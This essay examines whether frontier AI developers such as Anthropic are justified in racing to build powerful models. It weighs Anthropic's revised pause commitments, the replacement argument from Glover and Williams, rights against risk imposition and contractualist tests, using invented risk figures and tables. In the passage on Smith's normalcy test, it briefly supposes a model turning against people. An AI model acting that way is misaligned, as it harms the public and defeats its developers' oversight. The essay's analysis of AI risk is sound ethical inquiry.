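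A pause might still warn others of the danger, though Karnofsky expects that in the political climate of early 2026 it would have made Anthropic look deluded and helped its rivals recruit staff and raise money. He adds that the leader in a race is often the most credible party to propose a draw. The evidence of danger might also remain too ambiguous to persuade others, a problem he calls the "grey zone".

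Karnofsky's most unusual argument is that the promise distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. If Anthropic concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require a pause that could severely damage the company and, in his view, do the public little good. He says there was enormous pressure to find that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that safeguards were on track. He felt that pressure himself, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. He expects the company to find it easier to be honest about risk when an unwelcome finding no longer requires a pause.

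This is a serious point against promises that a company enforces on itself, but it also raises a problem for the view Karnofsky is defending. If people at Anthropic find it hard to judge a model's capabilities impartially when one answer would badly hurt the company, they will presumably also find it hard to judge whether Anthropic makes the world safer, since a negative answer would hurt the company even more. Having outsiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold would also address this bias, without requiring Anthropic to give up the pause.

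Critics of the change objected that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as binding, and that people had chosen careers on that understanding. Karnofsky replies that he always expected a first attempt to change a great deal, though he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The dispute matters here because the benefit of having a careful developer depends on its staying careful as competition grows. A company that loosens its promises as they become harder to keep gives some evidence that it may not stay careful, though the evidence is weaker if the old promises really were mistakes.

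Anthropic kept some conditional commitments, which require restraint only if its competitors meet certain conditions. They cover models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match those measures, delaying if necessary.

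These promises fit this view well, since Anthropic would hold back when doing so would not give the lead to a less careful developer. But they don't cover the situation that worries Anthropic most, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

A developer can oppose pausing alone and still want everyone to slow down. In September 2026 Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed first placing outside evaluators in the companies, then agreeing on limits among companies in democracies, then coordinating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to taking only the first of these steps on its own.

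### The weapons scientist and George

Philosophers discussed the replacement argument long before modern AI. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover is sympathetic to judging actions by their consequences, so he cannot just dismiss the argument, but he notes that people could excuse almost anything in the same way, including work as a hired killer.

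Glover replies that the scientist overlooks some consequences of his choice. The weapons may be the same whoever takes the job, but other things will differ. If the scientist refuses, he could look for useful research that the other applicants might not have chosen. Refusing on principle may also slightly discredit weapons work among his colleagues, while taking the job makes it more respectable. He could still campaign against the research after joining, but he would look like a hypocrite.

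Some effects reinforce themselves. Glover calls these spirals and gives the example of a currency that people abandon because others are abandoning it. An AI race could work similarly, since each company's haste gives the others a reason to hurry. A company that counts only the direct effect of its own entry would then underestimate the harm.

A company also cannot dismiss its contribution to the race just because it is too small to notice. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from each of the 100 bowls. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

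Glover doesn't think these considerations always defeat the replacement argument. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good than harm by taking the job. The side effects matter more when the person refusing is famous, as in Glover's example of Bertrand Russell. A leading AI company is much closer to Russell than to the obscure scientist. Its participation makes the race more respectable, and people would notice if it left. Its prominence also gives it more influence while it stays.

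He also rejects the easy reply to the argument, "What if everyone acted the same way?" A country in a balance of terror that asked this might decide to disarm, and be destroyed when no one else did. Anthropic has a similar fear about pausing alone.

Bernard Williams gave a stronger case for taking the job in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist in poor health with small children, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a post researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but if he declines, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with greater zeal. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effect on everyone's welfare, would say that George should obviously accept.

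Williams doubts this is the right answer, and thinks a theory that makes it obvious has left something out. George's opposition to these weapons is among the commitments that make him who he is. A utilitarian treats it as one more preference to weigh, and expects him to abandon it as soon as other people's plans make that useful. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, and traces it to the assumption that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do.

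Glover replies to another of Williams's cases, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free nineteen if a visitor, Jim, kills the other one. He argues that someone who refuses in order to keep his hands clean may be putting his own virtue above other people's lives. Strong moral feelings can also be mistaken. An atheist who grew up going to church may feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday, and would be right to ignore that guilt.

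George has an important advantage over a frontier developer. There is only one job, so by taking it he keeps the zealot out and slows the research. An AI company's rivals keep working after it enters, and it has to move about as fast as they do to stay at the frontier, so any benefit has to come from its safety work and influence. To make the same argument as George, a company would have to show that its presence has made some rival's project smaller or slower.

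The objection from integrity also fits some employees better than it fits the company. Amodei says he has worked on AI because he believes it could cure diseases and create abundance, so he isn't betraying his deepest commitments by building it. Carlsmith's position is closer to George's. He thinks humanity isn't ready for this work and that Anthropic could play a part in human extinction. But he still thinks some people concerned about safety are right to work at AI companies, even ones that do more harm than good overall, because an employee's own work can push in a better direction than the company's.

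That may well justify Carlsmith's decision to take the job, but it does not justify the company's decision to release a model, since a safety researcher can have good reasons to join a company that ought to stop.

### Self-serving reasoning, and opposing the race from outside

This view gives a company a moral reason to develop frontier AI when it already has a financial one. Anthropic has raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. It and OpenAI have been competing for dominance before stock market listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Any company can also claim to be the careful one. If several enter the race because they believe this about themselves, some are probably wrong, and together they have sped up the race.

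Readers of Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* have made the charge against him personally. One commenter thought that the essay read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that he was using convoluted reasoning to defend taking the job. Another asked why he was comfortable accepting shares in the company when his work might lead him to conclude that further training or deployment was unsafe.

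A defender replied that Carlsmith weighed the objections differently from his critic. Carlsmith says he will arrange his finances so that he can comfortably leave or see the shares lose value, and he admits that some risk of distortion remains. A suspect motive also doesn't make an argument false. If rivals are more dangerous and Anthropic does restrain them, the argument holds even though Anthropic profits.

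The reply is weaker because nobody knows a developer's chance of being the one that matters, how much safer its system would be, or how much it speeds up its rivals. A company with a great deal to gain can bias each estimate slightly in its own favour without saying anything it knows to be false, and the table above shows how small these biases need to be to change the conclusion. Carlsmith is also wary of hopes that depend on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost. He thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

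The commenter who had accused Carlsmith of tying himself in knots replied to the defender that Carlsmith had ignored an obvious alternative, which was to oppose the race from outside. The commenter said Carlsmith could have worked for an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator.

Carlsmith considers work on restraining AI development extremely important, but he gives two reasons for not quitting AI companies to focus on it. The first is that a pause mainly gives researchers time to learn how to make AI safe, so somebody has to do that research. The second is that people inside a company may be well placed to promote restraint, because the company can share credible evidence of danger, set an example in testing for it and support regulation. These reasons work better as a defence of an individual than of a company, because Carlsmith can do safety research at Anthropic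 without deciding what it releases, and others can campaign outside.

The objection changes the comparison for the company, because the worked example assumed that a careful developer that stayed out would do nothing, leaving the risk at 30%. If its founders and staff instead campaigned for regulation and published safety research, and this lowered the rivals' risk to 25%, staying out would be slightly better than entering, which gave a risk of 25.5% even with no effect on the race. It is uncertain whether outsiders could achieve that much, and they would have less money and perhaps less access to the strongest models. But Carlsmith describes much the same work when he considers what Anthropic might do after dropping out, so a company that relies on this view should explain why it would achieve less by staying out.

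## The view that imposing the risk wrongs people whatever others do

A company that asks whether the world is safer with it developing frontier AI is comparing outcomes, and many people think this leaves out the claims of those it endangers. On their view, everyone has a right not to be exposed to serious danger without agreeing to it. A developer that releases a dangerous model violates this right, and the equal recklessness of other companies does not excuse it.

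*Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that a calculation of total benefit draws no moral distinction between accepting a serious danger for one's own gain and exposing someone else to that danger for the same gain. A mountaineer who takes a 1% chance of dying to enjoy the view from a summit may be foolish, but if he makes a stranger take that chance so that he can enjoy the view, he wrongs the stranger.

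### What is wrong with a risk that harms nobody

Suppose someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger and the gun doesn't fire. The stranger wakes up unhurt and never finds out. Almost everyone thinks the player did something seriously wrong, but philosophers disagree about why. The disagreement matters for AI because no release has yet caused a global catastrophe, so people who complain about that danger can only be complaining about the risk itself.

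In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described rights as "side constraints", meaning limits on what a person may do in pursuing any goal, including the goal of protecting rights. Suppose a mob enraged by a crime is burning and killing its way through a town, and will stop if someone punishes an innocent man for the crime. Punishing him might minimise the total number of rights violations, but Nozick thinks it would still be wrong, because the man has only one life and gets nothing in return for losing it.

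If exposing people to a grave risk violates their rights, a rival's recklessness would not cancel those rights. A developer would be wrong to violate them, even to prevent a worse company from violating them more.

Nozick was less sure how far rights protect people from risk. He thought the basic wrong was crossing a person's boundary without consent. One reason he gave for prohibiting such acts, even when victims would be compensated, is that people would live in fear of them. A very small risk might frighten nobody, and he found no principled way to say how small a risk must be to violate no one's rights.

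Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that there is a right against risk as such. *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (Zimmerman 2006) discusses a case from her essay *Imposing Risks* (1986), in which she turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. Thomson held that she ought not to have caused the death, but that she was permitted to turn on the stove. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), she holds that someone who plays Russian roulette on another person acts wrongly because he imposes a high risk of death without justification, and that this explains the wrong without appealing to the victim's rights. On her account, a reckless AI release could still be wrong, but it is less clear that the people exposed would have a special claim against the developer.

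McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, argues that people have a right that others not impose any risk of harm on them, which Thomson doubted. He thinks imposing a risk wrongs people by making their prospects worse. He measures how much worse by multiplying the severity of the harm by its probability, so a 10% chance of a ten-unit harm is as bad as a certain harm of one unit. The right would explain why consent can make a risk permissible, and why a person may use force to stop someone playing Russian roulette on her.

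The legal philosopher John Oberdiek, who later wrote *Imposing Risk* (2017), argues that the wrong is a loss of autonomy. According to a legal scholar's review on Jotwell, he compares imposing a risk to laying traps where another person might walk. Even if she never steps on one, she has fewer safe options. The reviewer objects that a risk often leaves the victim with just as many choices and merely makes one of them turn out badly. The objection is fair for roulette, since the sleeper wasn't choosing anything. It is also fair for extinction risk, because nobody can avoid it and a person's options look much the same until the catastrophe happens.

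A related idea may suit AI better. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical Risk for AI*, argue that people who have no say over a system's risks depend on those who do, and are in danger of being dominated by them. This complaint would apply even to a developer that made every decision well. But it is mainly about who decides, and it doesn't establish how much risk is too much.

### The problem of paralysis

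If people have a right against every risk, almost any action violates it. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of making toast, which carries a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Driving is far more dangerous. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some chance of setting off a global catastrophe, citing the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 that led to the First World War.

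A right not to be exposed to any risk, however small, would forbid releasing a spelling checker as well as a model that can design a virus, so it can't distinguish acceptable AI releases from unacceptable ones. Defenders of the right therefore need a way to permit ordinary risks without permitting grave ones.

### A threshold of probability

The simplest repair is to say that people have a right only against high risks. If the threshold were one in 100,000, driving past someone's house would usually be acceptable and ordinary Russian roulette would not.

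McCarthy tests this proposal with the case of a man who wants to get rid of a noxious chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbour faces a one-in-100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk. A threshold of one in 100,000 protects the neighbour but none of the people along the river, even though the expected number of deaths is 100,000 times higher if he uses the river.

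An AI release is like the river case, but on a far larger scale. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would fall below the threshold for each of eight billion people, so a developer could impose it without violating anyone's rights, even though the expected number of deaths is 8,000.

The threshold also fails to control risks that accumulate. Nozick noticed that many acts could each be too unlikely to cause harm to frighten anybody, but together pose a significant danger. If different people performed them, no one would be responsible for the resulting fear. He thought that banning every such act would be too strict, since some could go ahead without ill effect, but that choosing which to allow seemed to need a central authority. AI developers are in much the same position, since every release could pass the threshold while the total risk kept growing.

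A lower threshold would help with these cases, but the principle would still fail. Smith imagines a player who picks one revolver at random from an enormous set in which only one contains a bullet. With enough revolvers, the game is less likely to kill the victim than making toast is. Playing it still seems outrageous, and a bystander could rightly use force to stop it.

Smith's solution is to ask whether the harm would be a normal outcome of the act, meaning one that needs no special explanation. If making toast kills a neighbour, people will want to know what was wrong with the toaster or the wiring. If Russian roulette kills someone, the death needs no special explanation, however many revolvers the player had to choose from. Smith thinks people have a right against an act if their injury would be a fairly normal outcome of it.

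Applied to AI, this test would give a developer credit for safeguards rather than for a low estimate of risk. If a criminal used an unprotected model to attack a hospital, no special explanation would be needed, but if the model had several strong layers of protection, someone would have to explain how they all failed. The test is harder to apply to loss of control because developers understand their models' motives poorly. If a model turned against people, it would be hard to say whether this was a strange malfunction or a normal result of releasing a system its developer doesn't understand.

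### Letting benefits outweigh the right

McCarthy avoids paralysis without setting a threshold. He holds that people have a right against every risk, but he denies that rights are absolute. If someone urgently needs a drug to save his life and its owner is away, he may take what he needs, though he infringes the owner's rights and owes her compensation. McCarthy thinks a person may infringe a right if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right's holder.

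Small risks then need only small benefits to justify them, so people may drive to work. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting a badly injured person to hospital. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation is so risky that normally no benefit to others could justify it.

This principle would allow many AI releases, probably including that of a model that slightly raised the risk of fraud but helped millions of people with their work. A model with a 1% chance of killing everyone would be closer to the radiation case, and its usefulness to customers could hardly justify releasing it.

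The main objection is that this view lets trivial interests outweigh rights. Smith finds it jarring that a desire for toast could do so. The view also seems to permit roulette with enough revolvers if the player enjoys it as much as toast. McCarthy could answer that the roulette player intends to impose the risk, while the person making toast merely foresees it. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken and who plays the game only because someone has promised him a slice of toast. He has no wish to endanger anyone, but his conduct is hardly better than that of someone who plays for enjoyment.

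Smith's reply also matters for AI companies, which do not want to endanger anyone either. They are not malicious, but someone who imposes a grave risk for an ordinary commercial reward is not much better than someone who wants to endanger people.

### Paying for the risk

Another repair is to permit risky acts as long as somebody pays compensation. Nozick considers paying either only the people who suffer harm or everyone who bears the risk. Paying only those harmed is much easier to administer, and it could work reasonably well for many AI harms, since a company whose model wrecked a firm's database could pay to restore it.

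Death is harder to compensate because the victim is not there to receive the money. Nozick suggests that people could sell, while alive, the right to any compensation due for their death. A company that bought many such rights would pay each person in advance and collect the compensation if they died. This would not make up for the actual loss, but people might find the arrangement fairly satisfactory beforehand.

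This scheme fails for extinction because a promise to compensate the victims would be worthless, however rich the developer is. No one would buy a right to a payment that falls due only when everyone is dead, and the developer would not exist to make it.

The remaining option is to pay everyone in advance. If people would accept ten dollars each for a one-in-a-million risk of death, paying eight billion people would cost $80 billion, which is more than Anthropic has raised. If the price rose in proportion to the risk, a 1% risk would cost $100,000 each, or $800 trillion in total. Many people would refuse at any price, and money is little use to someone who expects to die along with all their heirs.

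Nozick also asks how people can be free to impose risks when they couldn't pay for the resulting harm, though he worries that forbidding all such acts would leave too little freedom. He is more definite that neighbours may stop a manufacturer from using a very dangerous process, and that they don't have to compensate him for the lost profit if he has other ways to earn a living. A frontier developer with safer products to sell would have no better claim to compensation if the public stopped a release.

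### A fair exchange of risks

People put up with the risks of traffic partly because they both impose and bear them. Nozick discusses the legal philosopher Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, since each would gain the same freedom. Nozick thinks such a system would still be unfair to some people. For example, a child killed by a car has borne the risk without ever getting the benefit of driving.

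The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that the main condition for imposing a risk is fairness to the person exposed. In his view, everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. An equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's own advantage can override this right, but a large benefit to other people is not enough.

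Driving can pass this test for most people, because even someone who never drives may benefit from ambulances and deliveries. But a society that built its roads through poor neighbourhoods and its hospitals elsewhere would probably fail the test.

Frontier AI deployment is harder to justify under Hansson's condition because the exchange of risks is very uneven. A developer exposes billions of people to a danger that nearly all of them could never impose in return. A farmer with no internet connection would die in an AI catastrophe just as surely as a paying subscriber, but gets much less from the product in the meantime. A developer could reply that AI will bring cheap medicine and growth to the farmer too. Hansson's condition would then require some assurance that these benefits will reach him and are worth the risk to him.

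The condition has an important advantage over a probability threshold because it applies to the whole system of risk-taking. A developer can't satisfy it by showing that one more release adds little risk if the industry as a whole exposes people to a danger that does not benefit them. But the choice of baseline is a problem here too. The present system might be bad for the farmer compared with a world that had no frontier AI, while a careful developer's participation might be good for him compared with a world in which only the least careful companies build it.

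### Why developers cannot ask everyone

The most direct way to respect the right would be to ask people's permission. Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate, and at first sight an AI company should also need people's consent before it deploys a model that puts their lives at risk.

Häggström doubts that this rule can be extended to large engineering projects. If every person affected could veto a project, no project that affected many people would go ahead. Even if only one person in a million objected to an AI release, there would be 8,000 vetoes. But he also cites Hansson's view that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because individuals could not opt out. Häggström thinks the closest comparison may be geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which would also affect nearly everyone on Earth.

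This is a good argument against individual vetoes, but it doesn't show that companies may go ahead without asking anyone. Häggström thinks they need collective consent, given democratically.

McCarthy argues that the difficulty of getting consent can excuse acting without it only if the benefits of the act already justify the risk. In that case, the person imposing the risk should still try to get consent, but may skip this if it would be unduly onerous. If the benefits do not justify the risk, the act is wrong without consent, however hard consent is to get. A developer therefore can't justify imposing a grave risk by arguing that eight billion people are too many to ask.

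### Two careless laboratories

Critics of the marginal-risk argument have compared AI companies with laboratories that make viruses more dangerous to study them. Suppose one such laboratory has security so poor that it runs a 1% risk of starting a pandemic every month. It would be absurd for its managers to conclude that their conduct had become acceptable when they learned that another laboratory was equally careless.

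The case is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the marginal-risk argument fails. If the two laboratories' accidents are independent, the chance of at least one accident within a year is about 21%. Closing either laboratory would cut that to about 11%, so someone who cared only about consequences would close the laboratory too.

A case tests the rights view only if the second laboratory makes the first one's carelessness irrelevant to what happens to the public. Suppose the second laboratory has already released the same virus, and everyone is certain to catch it, when the first stops locking its freezers. The first laboratory's managers are still behaving badly, but it is less obvious that they are wronging the public, who are no worse off as a result.

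The answer depends on what counts as imposing a risk. Smith defines the risk from making toast as the chance that the neighbour dies as a result of it, leaving aside the chance that he dies in a fire anyway. On this definition, the first laboratory may still impose a risk, because its own virus could be the one that infects somebody. McCarthy measures risk by how much worse the act makes a person's prospects, and in this case it seems to make them no worse. The claim that imposing a risk is wrong "whatever others do" is much stronger on Smith's definition, because on McCarthy's, other people's conduct can affect how much worse the act makes anyone's prospects.

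The same disagreement came up in an online argument about whether Anthropic should stop building frontier AI. One commenter said he would still ask a company to stop if it was going to kill him and his friends because it thought it would do so less harmfully than somebody else. He added that if several people plan to murder Bob, nobody else may join in with a plan that is slightly less likely to succeed.

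His opponent replied that Bob lives if nobody attacks him, but humanity might die even if Anthropic stopped. He compared a careful developer to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a fatally ill patient. The first commenter answered that a surgeon may not operate on people without their consent, even if the operation would probably help them.

The surgeon is the better comparison for a company that really lowers the risk, since such a company isn't trying to kill anyone. Bob would want the less deadly attack if it replaced a worse one, but not if it added to the others. But the reply about consent is also sound. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency because they can't ask and can reasonably presume that the patient would agree, but they may not treat a conscious adult who refuses. Some members of the public have already told the companies to stop, and the companies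 have not asked most of the others.

The opponent conceded that a company would be highly reckless to go on if it were the only possible source of the danger. So he didn't think good intentions or useful products could justify the risk, and his whole case depended on the existence of rivals.

### A release that would lower everyone's risk

The hardest case for the rights view is a deployment that makes every person safer. In the earlier invented example, a careful developer's entry reduced the total risk of catastrophe from 30% to 25.5%. Its own system had a 4.5% chance of causing the catastrophe, but the risk from its rivals fell from 30% to 21%. Suppose a single release would have exactly this effect.

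Someone who treats rights as absolute and uses Smith's measure of risk has to forbid the release. It would expose everybody to a 4.5% chance of dying because of this company, and nobody agreed to that. The release would also remove nine percentage points of risk, but on this view the rivals are responsible for that risk. The position is consistent, but people would have to accept a greater chance of death so that one company can avoid being the cause.

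The usual reason for treating rights as constraints also has less force in this case. Nozick objected to sacrificing one person for others, as when someone punishes an innocent man to calm a mob, but here the people who bear the company's risk are the same people it protects. An absolutist can still appeal to consent and say that people are entitled to refuse even an offer that would benefit them.

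Nozick left open whether a person may violate rights to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror". Human extinction would certainly qualify. An exception for such horrors would resemble the "extreme emergency" clause in Anthropic's first policy, but letting each company decide when it applies would be risky. The exception also fits the invented release poorly, because that release would leave a 25.5% chance of the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

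People who think rights can be outweighed can permit the release, though not automatically. If the burden is the company's own 4.5% risk and the benefit is the nine-point fall in its rivals' risk, the benefit is twice the burden. McCarthy says the good must be greater than the burden, and probably much greater, so a factor of two might not be enough. He also allows that some burdens may be too great for any amount of good to justify. But requiring a large surplus makes most sense when one person bears a burden for another's gain. When each person is safer overall, it is hard to see why a smaller benefit shouldn't be enough. If the risk imposed is measured only by people's overall prospects, the release would impose no net risk.

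This permission depends on the company being right about its effect on the total risk. If it instead speeds up the race enough to raise that risk, it will have made everyone's prospects worse without their consent and without the benefit that was supposed to justify the deployment. An honest mistake might make the company less blameworthy. But Jotwell reports Oberdiek's view that people have a duty to take reasonable care in investigating the relevant facts before they act, so the company would first have to show that it had investigated its effect on its rivals as carefully as the dangers of its own model.

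## The view that deployment must rest on terms everyone could accept

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. This theory, called contractualism, offers a way to respect each person's claims without needing everyone's actual consent. On this view, a developer wouldn't need permission from all eight billion people, but it would have to follow a rule that none of them had good reason to refuse.

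Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains that two constraints determine what counts as a good reason to reject a rule. People may object only on their own behalf, so a group cannot combine its members' small complaints into a large one. And a person cannot reasonably reject a rule because it burdens them if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

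In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician called Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station during the World Cup. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes and upset millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him anyway, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

Scanlon's test applies to general rules, and Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, describes it as comparing worlds that differ only in which rule people have adopted. If a rule let a developer release any model that added little risk, every developer could use it, and people could object to the resulting total risk. A developer might answer that its rivals will not follow any reasonable rule. Contractualists could then look for a special rule for developers with reckless rivals, but that rule would also have to be acceptable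 to the people exposed to the risk.

### Judging before the harm or after it

The test is easiest to apply when everyone knows how a rule will affect them. Nobody knows whom a new AI model will harm, and contractualists disagree about how to apply the test in such cases. Some judge a rule ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, while others judge it ex post, by what happens to the people it harms.

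Endörfer discusses a case in which planes occasionally shed parts that injure people on the ground. Ten million people live under the flight paths and never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being severely injured by a part. On the ex ante view, each of them can object only to their own risk, which is trivial compared with what travellers would lose if flying stopped. On the ex post view, somebody will almost certainly be severely injured, and that person's complaint outweighs any traveller's.

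Scanlon originally took the ex post view. Elizabeth Ashford objected that it forbids too much, since avoiding every remote risk to people who don't benefit would be extremely burdensome. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that it would rule out almost all risky conduct, because someone would be harmed under nearly any rule that allowed it, and would reject that rule if they knew this in advance. For example, few people would agree to a new bridge for others if they knew they would die as a result.

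Fried also objects to the ex ante view. People who don't know whom a rule will harm mostly prefer the rule with the best expected results for themselves. If the risks are evenly spread, that is roughly the rule with the best expected total across everyone. Contractualists then end up trading one person's life for small benefits to many others, which they had set out to avoid.

Aaron James and Rahul Kumar nevertheless defend ex ante versions. James notes that most people allow ambulances to break traffic rules, even though this puts everyone in more danger, because anyone may need an ambulance one day. Kumar would permit aviation if airlines took due care and anyone injured had a claim to compensation. According to Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), Scanlon later changed his mind.

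Endörfer thinks critics exaggerate how strict the ex post view is. He applies it only to foreseeable harms, those where the chance of at least one victim is close to 100%. He sets the threshold at an individual risk of roughly one divided by the number of people exposed. This is a little imprecise, since independent risks of that size give only a 63% chance of at least one victim, but it hardly matters for AI because so many people are exposed. If each of eight billion people had an independent one-in-a-billion risk, the chance of at least one victim would be 99.97%.

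### Frick's vaccines and miners

Johann Frick developed the ex ante view furthest, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. A safe vaccine would save them all but leave each child with one paralysed leg. A risky vaccine would give each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. About a thousand children would probably die, but Frick thinks doctors should choose the risky vaccine.

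Rüger illustrates the reasoning by assigning invented values of 10 to a healthy life, 8 to a life with a paralysed leg and 0 to death. The risky vaccine is then worth 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, to each child, and the safe one is worth 8, so anyone choosing for a single child would take the risk. Frick treats the larger case as a million copies of this choice, so the doctors can tell every family that they did what was best for their child.

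Frick's argument relies on the ex ante Pareto principle, under which people should choose an option if it gives every person a higher expected value than any alternative. He would reject a vaccine with the same death toll if it were certain to fail for a thousand children whom doctors had already identified. He would choose the safe vaccine instead, because those children would have nothing to gain from the other one.

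The ex ante view also seems to permit some horrible schemes. Everyone might expect to benefit from a rule that let doctors choose a few people at random and force them into dangerous experiments. Frick therefore adds a decomposition test. As Suikkanen explains it, a policy with several stages is acceptable only if the acts at each stage can be justified to each person at that time. The experiments fail this test because doctors would eventually have to force them on a particular person who has every reason to refuse.

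Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve reject the Pareto principle in *Decide As You Would with Full Information!* (2013). They argue that if people know they would choose an option once they had all the facts, they should choose it now. A loss that is certain to fall on somebody matters even when nobody knows who will bear it.

One of Rüger's cases shows why this is persuasive. A villain has put 26 hostages in opaque boxes. He will either shoot at one box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but leave the hostages slightly disfigured. Someone has to choose for him without knowing who is in which box. If an unharmed life is worth 10, a disfigured life 9.5 and death 0, killing one hostage gives each hostage an expected value of 9.62, and disfiguring 25 gives each 9.52, so the ex ante view favours the killing. But if the boxes were transparent,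 a contractualist would save the person in the thin-glass box, whoever it was, so anyone who follows Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve should save that person even when the boxes are opaque.

In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) takes a middle position that depends on whether the victim's fate is already settled. Suppose a dust cloud will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic trait. That person already exists and can object to certain death, even though nobody knows who it is. If a roulette wheel will instead pick the victim at random, no Californian can object to more than a tiny risk. On this view, a companion app that is bound to harm users with a particular psychological weakness would be harder to justify than a model that criminals might use against random victims.

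A case about miners raises a problem for Frick's own view. The same money could either rescue one trapped miner or reduce the risk of death for each of 100 future miners from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue the trapped man, because he faces certain death and so has the strongest claim. With 1,000 future miners, the money would save 20 lives on average, but Frick's theory would still favor the trapped man. Frick admits that this goes too far, and would then also consider people's overall well-being. Rüger replies that the ex post view could use the same remedy, and that a theory is less valuable if other principles have to keep correcting it.

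### A hundred releases

Suppose developers make 100 releases, each of which exposes everyone to an independent 0.1% risk of death. If the rest of a person's life is worth 1,000 units, the risk from each release is an expected loss of about one unit. If each release, taken alone, also brings everyone benefits worth 1.5 units, each person can expect to gain about half a unit from it. On the ex ante view, nobody could reasonably reject such a release.

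The full series gives each person a 9.5% risk of death. Whether it is worth that risk depends on what the benefits are worth together and what else the developers could have done:

| What developers do | Each person's risk of death | Benefits to a survivor | Expected change for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One release | 0.1% | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 100 releases whose benefits add up fully | 9.5% | 150 | +40.5 |
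| 100 releases whose benefits overlap | 9.5% | 90 | −13.8 |
| Ten larger releases, each with a 0.2% risk | 2.0% | 140 | +117.4 |

If the benefits add up fully, the series improves everyone's prospects despite the 9.5% risk. When each release adds enough benefit beyond what earlier releases already provide to be worth its risk, the whole series is worth its risk too.

The series fails if the benefits overlap, as when several companies' models speed up the same office work. Each release is still worth 1.5 units compared with having none of them, so a developer that considers only its own model will approve its release. But together the releases are worth 90 units, less than the roughly 105 needed to justify the total risk.

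Even when the benefits add up fully, people might reasonably reject the 100 releases because ten larger ones would provide almost as much benefit with far less risk. Yunmeng Cai, whose work Endörfer discusses, argues that people can reject a risk if they could get a similar benefit more safely. A developer that asks only whether to release its next model never considers the safer alternative. Some people would also accept a 0.1% risk for a small gain but refuse a 9.5% risk for a gain a hundred times as large.

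Most of these authors give reasons to judge the policy. Scanlon's test concerns general rules, and Suikkanen stresses that each rule covers a range of cases. Kumar and Endörfer ask whether to permit aviation, which involves many flights. The ban on combining complaints applies only to the complaints of different people. Scanlon allows one person to combine her own objections, so each person can object to the full 9.5%.

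Frick's decomposition test requires every stage of a policy to be acceptable, but it doesn't imply that a policy is acceptable whenever each stage is. A developer therefore can't use it to show that a series of releases is acceptable because each release passed. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, gives more support to judging acts one at a time. He notes that if people run small risks of serious harm often enough, the harm will surely occur, but that running those risks still seems permissible.

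That seems right for driving, where most people would also accept the lifetime risk. It is much less convincing for AI if people would refuse the total risk. Developers also plan their models in series, and "release whenever the next gain exceeds the next risk" is itself a policy. It is therefore better to judge the policy than each release, although a single developer controls only its own part of that policy.

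### A harm that would strike everyone at once

If eight billion people each face an independent 0.1% risk of death, about eight million will die. If the risks all depend on one catastrophe, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody dies and a 0.1% chance that everyone does. The expected number of deaths is eight million in both cases, and each person's prospects are the same, so the ex ante view treats the two cases alike.

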